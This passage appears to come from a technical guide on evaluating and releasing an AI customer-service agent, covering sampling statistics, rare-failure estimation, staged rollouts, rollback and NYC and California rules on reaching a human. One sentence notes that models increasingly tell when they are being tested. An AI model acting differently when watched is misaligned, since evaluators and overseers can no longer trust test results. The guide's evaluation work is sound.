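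The team can run fewer trials by using a sequential test, which stops once the answer is clear. After each trial, a program recalculates how much better the results fit a good agent than a bad one, and it ends the test when the evidence passes a preset limit. Suppose a good agent succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 80%, and the team accepts a 5% risk of failing the good agent and a 10% risk of passing the bad one. The team needs about 100 trials if it fixes the number in advance, but only about 55 on average with a sequential test.

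A team can also run only some of the cases. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, September 2026) tested this on an agent at Meta that answers questions about data. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The researchers designed several shortcuts using the earlier half of 574 past runs, then checked how closely each one matched the full score on the later half.

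The two best shortcuts start from a statistical model of the old results. In its simplest form, the model gives each question a difficulty and each run of the agent an ability:

chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A program builds a fixed subset of 200 questions by sorting all 519 by difficulty, dividing them into 200 bands of two or three, and taking the middle question from each band. Every later run uses the same 200 questions and weights each result by the number of questions in its band.

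Adaptive testing picks the questions during the run. The program starts with a guess at the agent's ability, runs the question that would most improve the estimate, updates it, and repeats. In the simple model, that is the question whose chance of passing is closest to 50%. After 200 questions, the program estimates the pass rate for all 519 by adding the passes to the predicted chances for the other 319 and dividing by 519. The most accurate version allows for several abilities, since an agent may be good at one kind of question and poor at another.

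The table shows the average error, in percentage points, compared with the full score.

| Questions run | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.97 | 2.65 | 2.94 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 1.18 |

Despite these results, the team deployed the fixed subsets. The subsets need no calculations during a run, so all the questions can run in parallel. The engineers can also compare versions question by question, whereas adaptive testing may give two versions different questions, which would rule out McNemar's test on the full set of results. The fixed subsets also worked on five other families of agents without adjustment, with an average error of 1.47 points at 200 questions. She and Lin still recommend rebuilding the subset after major changes and running the full benchmark from time to time.

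A third shortcut is to reuse the old result for any question that nearly always passes or nearly always fails. This did worse than random selection. It is also a poor way to find regressions, because a new failure on a question that always used to pass would go unnoticed.

She and Lin warn that they measured how well the shortcuts estimate scores and rankings, not how often the shortcuts miss a regression or raise a false alarm. If an update made the agent fail five more of the 519 questions, the full score would fall by only about one point, less than the fixed subset's average error. Adaptive testing may also skip important customer-service cases. The agent should pass a test for leaked addresses every time, so the result is easy to predict, and a program that selects informative questions is unlikely to pick it. The retailer should always run such cases.

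### Planting faults to test the gate

A team can test whether its gate catches regressions by causing some on purpose. Bhardwaj describes faults in four parts of an agent: the instructions, the tools, the model, and the documents and other text the model receives. Examples are deleting an instruction, removing a tool, switching to an older model and cutting a document short. The test suite's score is the share of planted faults it catches, excluding any that don't change the agent's behavior.

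The retailer might test its release gate by planting faults, such as deleting the instruction to check the customer's email address, raising the $200 refund limit to $2,000, or bringing back last year's returns policy. It should also try harmless edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, because a gate that blocks everything would catch every fault. The share of faults caught is only a rough guide when there are few faults. If the gate catches nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%. Real regressions may also be subtler than the planted ones.

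Maiorano planted faults in a system that used GPT-4.1 to sort support tickets into queues. Removing key safety rules from the prompt cut the share of tickets that passed the policy checks from 96.7% to zero on a set of customer-support tickets, and from 93.3% to zero on a set of IT tickets. But the share sorted correctly rose from 28.3% to 35.0% on the customer-support tickets and from 38.3% to 40.0% on the IT tickets. The release gate rejected both versions, whereas a gate that checked only sorting accuracy would have approved them.

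A fall to zero is easy to catch, so a second planted fault, which biased the sorting, is more informative. On the IT tickets, it lowered the policy pass rate only from 93.3% to 91.5%, and the gate rejected that version too. With 60 tickets, the difference is about one ticket, so a gate this sensitive might also reject harmless changes. The experiment included no harmless changes, so the rate of such rejections is unknown.

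The paper's tables also show an unintentional regression. A revised prompt made the system faster, but its policy pass rate fell from about 97% to 89% on the customer-support tickets and from about 96% to 88% on the IT tickets. Regressions that come with an improvement are probably more common in practice than the loss of every safety rule.

### What to run when

Song proposes four levels of testing, from quick checks on every change to a full comparison before release. For the retailer, they might look like this, with invented numbers:

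| When | What runs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | The ordinary code around the model, with scripted model replies | None |
| Every change to the agent | 30 cases chosen by risk, three trials each, new version only | 90 |
| Every week | The 150 visible cases, five trials each, plus generated variants | At least 750 |
| Before every release, including a change of model | All 200 cases, five trials each, both versions | 2,000 |

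The small set should contain every safety case, every case for the rule that is changing, failures the team has fixed before, and a few ordinary conversations. Song expects this to be 5% to 15% of the suite. If the safety cases alone come to more than that, the retailer should run a larger set rather than drop any. Song also rules out using a cheaper model for these runs, because models differ in how well they follow instructions.

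The small set can't replace the full suite. If a change broke five of the 200 cases, a random 30 would miss all five 44% of the time. Choosing cases related to the change makes a miss less likely, but a new sentence about gift cards can also alter how the agent handles a complaint about a broken kettle.

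## What test results can say about rare failures

A suite of 200 test cases can show whether the invented retailer's agent handles a failed kettle refund. It is much weaker evidence about a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations, which would affect 20 of the retailer's customers a week. The agent could pass all 200 cases and still fail this way.

### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 500 requests picked at random from live traffic and finds no serious error. If the agent's true failure rate is p, each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

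(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 500 conversations the bound is 0.6%, or 120 of the retailer's 20,000 a week.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies apply it to side effects that nobody in a trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, and it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so a small trial of a harmless drug will still produce a high number. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for any confidence level.

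The table shows how many random cases the retailer would need to support a given claim with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures a week at that rate | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every five weeks | 300,000 | 470,000 |

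The 300,000 conversations in the last row equal 15 weeks of the retailer's entire traffic. At the three cents a trial that Bhardwaj paid, they would cost only about $9,000, but somebody would have to supply 300,000 realistic situations and grade the results.

A clean result may just mean that the grader missed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report finding none. If the retailer's judge passes 20% of bad conversations, as in the earlier example, the upper bound on the failure rate after 500 clean cases rises from 0.6% to 0.75%, or 150 conversations a week.

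Here too, repeated trials of the same case provide less evidence than trials of different cases. If the 500 trials were 100 cases run five times each, the upper bound on the failure rate could be as high as 3%, or 600 conversations a week.

### Why a suite is not a random sample

The rule of three also assumes that the cases are a random sample of what customers ask, which is almost never true of a customer-service suite. The retailer chose its 200 cases because an earlier version failed them, because they test the limits of a policy, or because an attacker might try them. OpenAI similarly builds some of its safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled poorly, so it warns in the *GPT-5.6* system card that the error rates do not represent average live traffic.

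A suite of hard cases tends to make the agent look worse than it is. But the agent may look better than it is if engineers have tuned it to those same cases, or if the suite lacks whole kinds of request that it handles badly. Models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested, which OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* gives as another reason to distrust such results. The pass rate alone doesn't show which of these effects is largest, so an agent that passes 95% of tests could fail on more than 5% of live requests, or on far fewer.

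### Reweighting by traffic share

Part of the problem is easy to fix if the team knows how common each kind of request is. Suppose the retailer's 1,000 trials give these invented results:

| Kind of request | Share of live traffic | Trials | Trials with a serious error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and order status | 60% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Returns and refunds | 35% | 600 | 24 | 4% |
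| Complaints and disputes | 5% | 300 | 45 | 15% |

The agent made a serious error in 70 trials, or 7%, which would mean 1,400 errors a week. Weighting each error rate by its share of traffic gives

0.60 × 1% + 0.35 × 4% + 0.05 × 15% = 2.75%

or 550 errors a week. That is closer to the 320 that careful review found, but still much too high.

The remaining gap arises within categories. Most customers' refund requests are ordinary, but most of the suite's refund cases are ones that an agent once got wrong. Changing the weight of the whole category can't correct for that. Reweighting works if the team fills each category with randomly chosen conversations of that kind. The suite can then safely include a larger share of complaints than real traffic does.

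Reweighting also needs enough cases in the big categories. Delivery accounts for 60% of the result but has only 20 cases, and two more errors there would raise the estimate from 2.75% to 3.95%. If gift cards make up 2% of traffic and the suite has no case about them, reweighting can't help. The agent could make anywhere from zero to 400 gift-card errors a week.

A team can't replace new tests of a language model by reweighting its old logs. Reweighting gives the most weight to conversations in which the old version happened to act as the new one would. Gonuguntla explains that language models can write any text, so the old version would hardly ever have produced the new version's messages, and the logs contain almost nothing to reweight.

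To estimate how often a new model will fail, OpenAI's researchers take recent real conversations, delete the old model's reply, have the new model write another, and count the bad ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations, and that for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at any live data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers kinds of misbehavior whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For these, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

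The retailer could do the same with 3,000 of its own conversations, chosen at random. If none fails, that would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. However, each test covers only a single reply, and the recording still won't contain the result of any new lookup.

### Requests that the sample doesn't contain

Reweighting requires a list of request types, and no list is complete. The Good–Turing rule estimates the share of traffic that the list leaves out. If reviewers sort a random 2,000 of the retailer's conversations by type, and 60 types appear exactly once, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%. At that rate, about 600 conversations a week are of types that the sample doesn't contain.

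This is because 60 of the 2,000 conversations are each of a type that none of the other 1,999 shares. A conversation therefore has about a 3% chance of being of a type not found in a sample of this size, and the same should hold for the next one to arrive.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee for this rule. For N random conversations, the error is, with probability at least 1 − γ, no larger than

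1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

With N = 2,000 and γ = 0.05, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the rule guarantees only that unseen types make up less than about 14% of traffic. The margin is this wide because the guarantee must hold for every possible mix of types, and the usual error is much smaller. If another 25 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the margin at about one point either way.

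The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide requests into types. If they treat "lost gift card" and "expired gift card" as separate types, more types will appear only once and the estimate will go up. The estimate also doesn't show what the missing requests are or how the agent would handle them.

A type of request that has appeared once no longer counts as unseen, but one conversation is too little to test how the agent handles it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing rule to estimate the share of traffic whose types appear fewer than a chosen number of times. The retailer could have its agent escalate requests of those types until it has tested the agent on them properly.

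### Oversampling dangerous situations

Some situations are too rare to appear often in a random sample but too dangerous to leave untested. Suppose 0.5% of the retailer's customers, 100 a week, report an appliance that sparked or burned. A random 2,000 conversations would contain about ten of these reports. The team could instead test 1,000 typical ones. If the agent tells the customer to go on using the appliance in 20 of them, it fails 2% of the time in that situation, and the rate over all traffic is

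0.5% × 2% = 0.01%

or two conversations a week. Random testing would take about 200,000 conversations to turn up 20 such failures.

The general method, importance sampling, weights each failure by how likely its situation is in live traffic divided by how likely it was in the test.

A program can also find what to oversample. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed this with school math problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions. The program fills the blanks at random, records which values appear in the problems the model gets wrong, uses those values more often in the next round, and repeats. It keeps drawing some problems purely at random so that no single failure gets an enormous weight.

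For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this took 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. For a Qwen model on another template, it took only 4 to 16 times fewer. On that second template, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

Despite the title, the measured failure rates were mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template in which failures were too rare to find. They also knew exactly how likely each version of a problem was, because they had defined the distribution themselves. The retailer knows how likely different prices and delivery dates are, because they are in its order database, but not how likely customers are to describe a burning smell in a particular way.

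An agent can also, on rare occasions, fail on a message it usually handles well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When its word choice could vary, it gave at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts for 74% of the requests.

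To measure such probabilities, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that harmful replies became common. They then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the unaltered model was to write it, relative to the altered one. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For one request, innocent rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Rewording had little effect on most leading models' average accuracy on τ-bench, but rare failures may be far more sensitive to it.

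A company that rents its model can't alter the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered and devotes more of its samples to half-written replies that seem to be heading for a failure, but it also relies on the model's internal state. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions, and testing a refund conversation would require a simulated customer as well.

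Oversampling is most misleading when it misses a kind of failure. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that blends a model with a version that fails often, then extrapolates back to the original. A commenter gave a counterexample in which the failure is an insult. If the failure-prone version only ever says "numbskull" and the original is more likely to say "buffoon", the method will greatly underestimate the risk of an insult.

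*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that in importance sampling, a kind of failure that is rarely sampled gets an enormous weight when it does appear, so the estimate varies widely or collapses. A search for inputs that cause the rarest failures often finds none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the estimate then falls to zero, which a hurried reader could mistake for perfect safety. The retailer could make the same mistake by running 1,000 test cases about sparking kettles and none about overheating batteries.

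### Forecasting from the worst scores

The methods above all have to produce some failures before they can count them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, instead estimates how likely each test input is to cause a failure. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of inputs.

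Suppose that among the retailer's random cases, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 1%. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−3 and 10^−2. For ten times as many cases, the exponent has shrunk from 3 to 2, or by a factor of 1.5. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same factor:

| Random cases | Exponent | Highest failure probability to expect |
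|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% (forecast) |

If p is the failure probability that one case in n exceeds, then −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and storms, gives reasons to expect this pattern in many settings. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores.

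They tested the method on 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

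Angell and colleagues also got accurate forecasts for unseen requests, but their test was easy. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and divided them at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both the sample and the set they were forecasting.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a harder test. It used real user messages that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a chatbot's reply would begin with an offensive word. With samples of 44 messages, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the size of deployment where each model's forecast did worst, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times higher than predicted. With samples of 5,000 messages, the forecasts for four out of five risk scores were instead too high on average, perhaps because some scores stop rising near a natural maximum.

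The forecast is most likely to be dangerously low when a rare kind of input is missing from the sample. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, the model had to keep a password secret, and optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the messages. A sample of 44 messages contains no attacks 87% of the time, while a sample of 891 almost always contains at least one. If the sample has no attacks, the line describes only ordinary messages, and drawing it a better way would not help. At the retailer, 0.32% of traffic is 64 conversations a week, and a random sample of 200 would miss a type that rare about half the time.

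Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and a company that rents its model usually can't train it this way. For the retailer, a forecast is more useful as a warning than as a basis for approving a release. If the worst cases already fail 1% of the time, more customers will probably bring worse cases.

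### Why adversarial cases are still worth running

An adversarial suite can uncover a cause of failure that engineers can remove, though it can't measure how often an agent fails. Kim and colleagues found that a few causes can explain most failures. In one math template, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7, and two other models had similar weak spots. Customer-service failures may be less concentrated, but a team that finds even one such cause can prevent many failures by removing it.

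Suppose a tester gets the retailer's refund tool to pay out on somebody else's order once in 500 hostile attempts. The retailer can't estimate a weekly rate from that result without knowing how many people will try the trick. If the tool checks that the order belongs to the customer in the chat, the trick will fail no matter how many people try it.

How often an attack has happened in the past is a poor predictor of how often it will happen, because attackers repeat whatever works. The flaw in Meta's account recovery may never have appeared in a random sample of conversations from early April, but within weeks attackers had used it on thousands of accounts.

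Jones and colleagues raise two objections to searching for failures. The search can find some that are too rare ever to matter, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place. The retailer can address the first by ranking the failures it finds by harm, and by considering carefully before adding an instruction to prevent something that no customer is likely to do. It has no similar remedy for the second, so when an adversarial run finds nothing, the agent may still have failures that the search missed.

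### Failures that no suite contains

Even a perfect random sample reflects only the customers, tools and policies of the weeks it came from. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in what users ask or attackers who adapt to the model, and they note that a trial with early users can't account for changes over time.

Somebody might discover that the retailer's agent will refund a "lost" parcel when shown a forged courier notice, and post the trick on a forum. No earlier conversation would contain it. The order database might also fail and return yesterday's records without an error message. The suite may include timeouts, but this fault looks like a normal answer, and the agent would talk to about 360 customers in three hours.

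An unannounced policy change is even harder to notice, because the tests are wrong in the same way as the agent. The marketing department might email customers that they can return Christmas presents until the end of January, and forget to tell the team that runs the agent. The agent keeps refusing returns after 30 days, but the mistake shows up only in live conversations because the expected outcomes in the test suite also use the old window, so the agent passes every returns case.

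The retailer can still limit the damage from failures it has not foreseen. It can tell the agent to escalate when a customer mentions an offer that the documents don't cover. It can also set a daily limit on automatic refunds and have staff approve each payment beyond it, which caps the losses from even an unforeseen scam.

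## Releasing in stages and measuring live conversations

No test suite would have covered the invented retailer's forged courier notice or unannounced Christmas offer. But its team can release a new version in stages, to limit how many customers deal with it before anyone knows how well it works. The new version talks to no customers at first, then to a few, and to everyone only if nothing has gone badly wrong.

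### Four stages

The conditions below are invented for the retailer, which has 20,000 conversations a week. We assume reviewers can grade 400 a week, 200 from each version.

| Stage | Customers who get the new version | Condition for starting | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen drafts | None | The version passes the release gate | A draft contains a prohibited action |
| Staff approve each refund | 5% | At most seven serious errors in 200 reviewed drafts | Staff correct or reject more than 5% of refunds |
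| Small share, no approval | 5% | Staff have decided on 300 refunds | A prohibited action, eight serious errors in a week's 200 reviewed conversations, or an escalation rate that is clearly above 15% |
| Full release | 25%, then 100% | Four weeks at 5% without a stop | As in the previous stage |

In the first stage, called shadow mode, the new version writes a reply to every live message, but the host program only saves it, and the current version answers the customer. The new version reads the real order database, so the team can discover a renamed field or a slow lookup that its test doubles didn't imitate. The refund tool has to remain a stand-in, or the retailer would pay some customers twice.

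As with replayed conversations, each draft tests only one reply, because the customer sees and responds to only the current version's message.

In the second stage, customers see the new version's replies, but a person approves each refund before it is paid. Song requires each approval to apply only to the item and action shown on the screen. If a staff member approves a $40 refund on the kettle order, the agent must not be able to use that approval to refund the $65 toaster. The screen also must not make the agent's proposal look more certain than it is, for example by showing a green "Confirmed" card when a lookup failed.

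Staff who have approved 200 correct refunds in a row may stop reading the details. The team can mix in a few wrong proposals on dummy orders and count how many the staff reject. If staff approve most of the wrong ones, a low rejection rate on real proposals is not evidence that the agent is good. Refund approval also doesn't stop the agent from making wrong statements, which the customer has already read by the time staff review the refund.

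The agent first acts alone in the third stage, often called a canary release. Song insists on this stage even after a good result in simulation, because the simulated customer and the grader may miss the same problems. The retailer should assign customers to versions at random and keep each customer on the same version. Otherwise, a customer who gets a wrong answer from the new version and writes again might reach the old one, and the team couldn't tell which version caused the repeat contact.

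PolyAI, which sells customer-service agents, reports that its clients often hold back updates because a mistake would reach everyone at once, so changes pile up. That makes the eventual release riskier, since nobody can easily tell which of 15 changes caused a new problem. A mistake does less harm when it reaches only 5% of customers, so the team can release changes one or two at a time.

### What the team must be able to restore

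Going back to the old version means restoring its model, instructions, tools and documents together, as listed in its release manifest. Suppose the new refund tool takes amounts in cents and the old one took dollars. If an engineer restores only the old instructions, the agent will request "40" for the $40 kettle and the customer will get 40 cents.

Documents need more care in a rollback than the other parts of the manifest. If the retailer cut its returns window from 30 days to 14 in the same week as the release, restoring the previous manifest would make the agent quote the old 30-day policy. The team should therefore test the old version with the new policy before the release.

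Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one has already done. The retailer may have paid wrong refunds, and after the Air Canada ruling it may have to honor wrong promises. Song also keeps records linking each conversation to the release manifest, the tool results and the decisions of the code that authorizes actions. The retailer can use these records to identify the customers who talked to the faulty version and write to them.

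Being able to turn off a single ability also helps. Song's review-checking agent has a switch that stops automatic publication and holds the reviews for a person. The retailer could similarly disable automatic refunds while the agent keeps answering delivery questions.

Turning the whole agent off is a much worse option once it serves everyone, because the staff's weekly load would rise from 3,000 conversations to 20,000. At a 5% share, the load would rise by only 850, or 28%. Staff could therefore plausibly take over completely only while the release is small.

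### What a small release can detect

The current agent makes a serious error in 1.6% of conversations. Suppose the new version makes one in 2.4%, which at full release would mean 160 more errors a week. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the team needs this many graded conversations from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual standard for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. With error rates of 1.6% and 2.4%, n is about 4,800, so reviewers who grade 200 conversations from each version a week would need 24 weeks.

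| New version's error rate | Extra errors a week at full release | Graded conversations per version | Weeks of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 80 | 17,300 | 87 |
| 2.4% | 160 | 4,800 | 24 |
| 3.2% | 320 | 1,430 | 7 |
| 4.8% | 640 | 470 | 2.4 |
| 8.0% | 1,280 | 170 | 0.9 |

A two-week trial will probably catch a version that makes five times as many errors, but it has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1.6% to 2.4%. Even if the trial finds no significant difference, the new version could still make 50% more errors than the old one.

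A 24-week test at a 5% share would do limited harm, since the worse version would make only eight extra errors a week. But hardly any company will spend half a year on each release, and by then the policies and customers' questions will have changed.

The team could save time by grading only the new version and comparing its error rate with the old version's 1.6%. That takes about 2,200 conversations, or five and a half weeks if reviewers do nothing else. However, this treats the old rate as exact, when it is an estimate. The team would also wrongly blame the new version for errors caused by a difficult Christmas season, which would have raised the old version's error rate too.

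Teams can detect differences sooner with measures that need no grading, because these cover every conversation. Suppose the new version gets 5% of traffic and is compared with the old version on the other 95%. If it escalates 18% of conversations instead of 15%, the team has an 80% chance of detecting the difference after the new version has handled about 1,350 conversations, which takes nine or ten days. An LLM judge could also grade every conversation, but the team would have to correct for its mistakes, which may differ between the two versions.

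Even a severe failure can go undetected in a small release. If a 5% share gives the new version 1,000 conversations a week, and it reads out another customer's address in an average of one conversation per 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one leak in a week. Reviewers who grade 200 of the week's conversations would see a leak in only 18% of weeks. A program should therefore check every trace for the prohibited actions that code can recognize.

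### Why weekly checks need a different test

A team that grades conversations for 24 weeks will want to look at the results before the end. If it runs an ordinary significance test every week and acts the first time the p-value falls below 0.05, it will find a "significant" difference between two equally good versions about a quarter of the time, because each test adds another chance of a false positive.

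A sequential test allows for this by setting a stricter standard at the early looks. In a design that is common in drug trials, named after O'Brien and Fleming, a team that plans five evenly spaced looks needs these p-values:

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required p-value | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.041 |

The chance of a false alarm over all five looks is then 5%. The trial needs at most about 3% more conversations than one with a single look at the end, and it can finish much earlier if the difference is large. As with adding test cases, the team has to set the schedule in advance.

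The retailer's rule of stopping at eight serious errors in 200 conversations is cruder. A version as good as the current one would trigger it in 1.6% of weeks, and a version with a 4.8% error rate would trigger it in about 75% of weeks. Over a four-week trial, the rule would wrongly stop a good version about 6% of the time, which is tolerable because the only result is a delay. Over 24 weeks, it would do so about a third of the time.

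### How containment counts customers who gave up

Containment, the share of conversations that end without an escalation, can rise while the service gets worse. Suppose a new version asks two more questions before it hands anyone to staff, and careful review gives these invented weekly figures at full traffic:

| How the conversation ended | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 14,000 | 13,600 |
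| The customer gave up | 2,830 | 3,800 |
| The customer left with a serious error | 170 | 200 |
| The agent escalated | 3,000 | 2,400 |

Containment rises from 85% to 88%, but the share of customers whose problem the agent solved falls from 70% to 68%. Nearly 1,000 more people a week give up, and each of them counts as a success under containment. Chatbots Behaving Badly's November article *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out that a customer with a free afternoon will keep trying, but one chasing a refund during a lunch break will give up.

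Every alternative has a weakness of its own:

| Measure | What it counts | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolution | Customers who answer yes when asked if the problem is solved | People who believe a wrong answer also say yes, and many don't reply |
| Repeat contact | Customers who return about the same order within 14 days | It misses people who gave up for good |
| Satisfaction | Ratings after the chat | A customer who gets too large a refund may be delighted |
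| Reversed actions | Refunds and other changes that staff later correct | It misses wrong statements and errors nobody noticed |

If asked that day, Moffatt would probably have confirmed that Air Canada's chatbot had answered the question. A customer's confirmation is more convincing when the company's records support it, so the retailer could count a refund as resolved only if the payment went through and the customer did not contact it again within 14 days. However, the results of a one-week trial would then be incomplete until the end of the third week.

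In a small release, reversed actions are too rare to reveal a change quickly. The retailer's agent refunds too much about 15 times a week, so a version handling 5% of conversations would do so less than once a week if it performed the same.

PolyAI's software splits live traffic between two versions and compares their containment, satisfaction and handling time, so that the client can move all traffic to the better version. An agent that quickly and politely gives a wrong answer could score well on all three. The retailer should choose between versions by confirmed resolutions and serious errors, and use containment only to predict how much work will reach its staff.

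### Rules on access to a person

On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. Companies would have to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine and offer a way to reach a person, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies had "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints". The rules were still a proposal on 4 November, according to Davy (2026), in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*.

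The draft covers old telephone menus as well as AI agents. A business would be engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable practice if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. A business that gives customers no way to reach a person would be presumed to break the rule unless it could show otherwise. Chatbots Behaving Badly describes the expected way as a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, including a callback within a stated time.

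At least once a year, businesses would also have to count how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. If a company treats every conversation without a transfer as resolved, the first count measures only containment. The count of returning customers helps check this, but 72 hours is short. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chat, and the count misses customers who give up for good. The required logs would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or got an alternative, but not whether that person then fixed the problem.

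California's 15-minute rule became law on 28 September, when the governor approved California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), and it takes effect in January. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a staff analysis of an earlier draft, explains the reason for the bill by stating that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them".

The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Faisal (2026) in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, businesses need only make a good-faith effort to meet the 15-minute limit during regular hours, and they can instead call back within one business hour or set an appointment within one business day. No single hold may last longer than 15 minutes, and the total wait may not exceed an hour. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation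 and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law.

If the retailer is large enough to be covered, it needs to record when each customer asks for a person and when one answers. Its test suite should include different ways of asking, such as "agent", "can I talk to someone" and "stop, I want a human". The law also makes a working rollback more valuable, because if the retailer had to turn its agent off at full release, the wait for staff would quickly grow far beyond 15 minutes. The law has an exception for unforeseen emergencies, but a company might struggle to use it after releasing a faulty version to everyone at once.

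### Weighting a review sample

Reviewers who have time for 400 conversations a week would find few errors in a purely random sample, so it is tempting to include extra escalated ones. Suppose they read 200 of the 3,000 escalated conversations and 200 of the other 17,000:

| Group | Share of traffic | Reviewed | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 15% | 200 | 10 | 5% |
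| Not escalated | 85% | 200 | 2 | 1% |

Together they found 12 errors in 400 conversations, or 3%, which would mean 600 errors a week. That figure is far too high because escalated conversations make up half of the sample but only 15% of traffic. Reweighting, as with the test results, gives

0.15 × 5% + 0.85 × 1% = 1.6%

or 320 errors a week. The 95% margin is about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 570. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group with only two errors. One more error there would raise the estimate by 85 a week, whereas one more among the escalated conversations would raise it by 15.

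A random sample of 400 would contain only about six errors but would estimate the overall rate very slightly more precisely. Reading extra escalated conversations is therefore a good way to collect failures for the test suite but does not improve the estimate.

When the team compares two versions, it has to weight each version's error rates by that version's own share of escalated conversations. Suppose the new version escalates 30% of conversations, with an error rate of 4% in those and 0.9% in the rest. Both rates are lower than the current version's, and with the current version's shares the overall rate would appear to fall to about 1.4%. With the correct shares it is 1.8%, or 366 errors a week, which is worse than the current version. The overall rate rises because the new version escalates more conversations, and errors are more common in those.

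### Sending each finding to the right place

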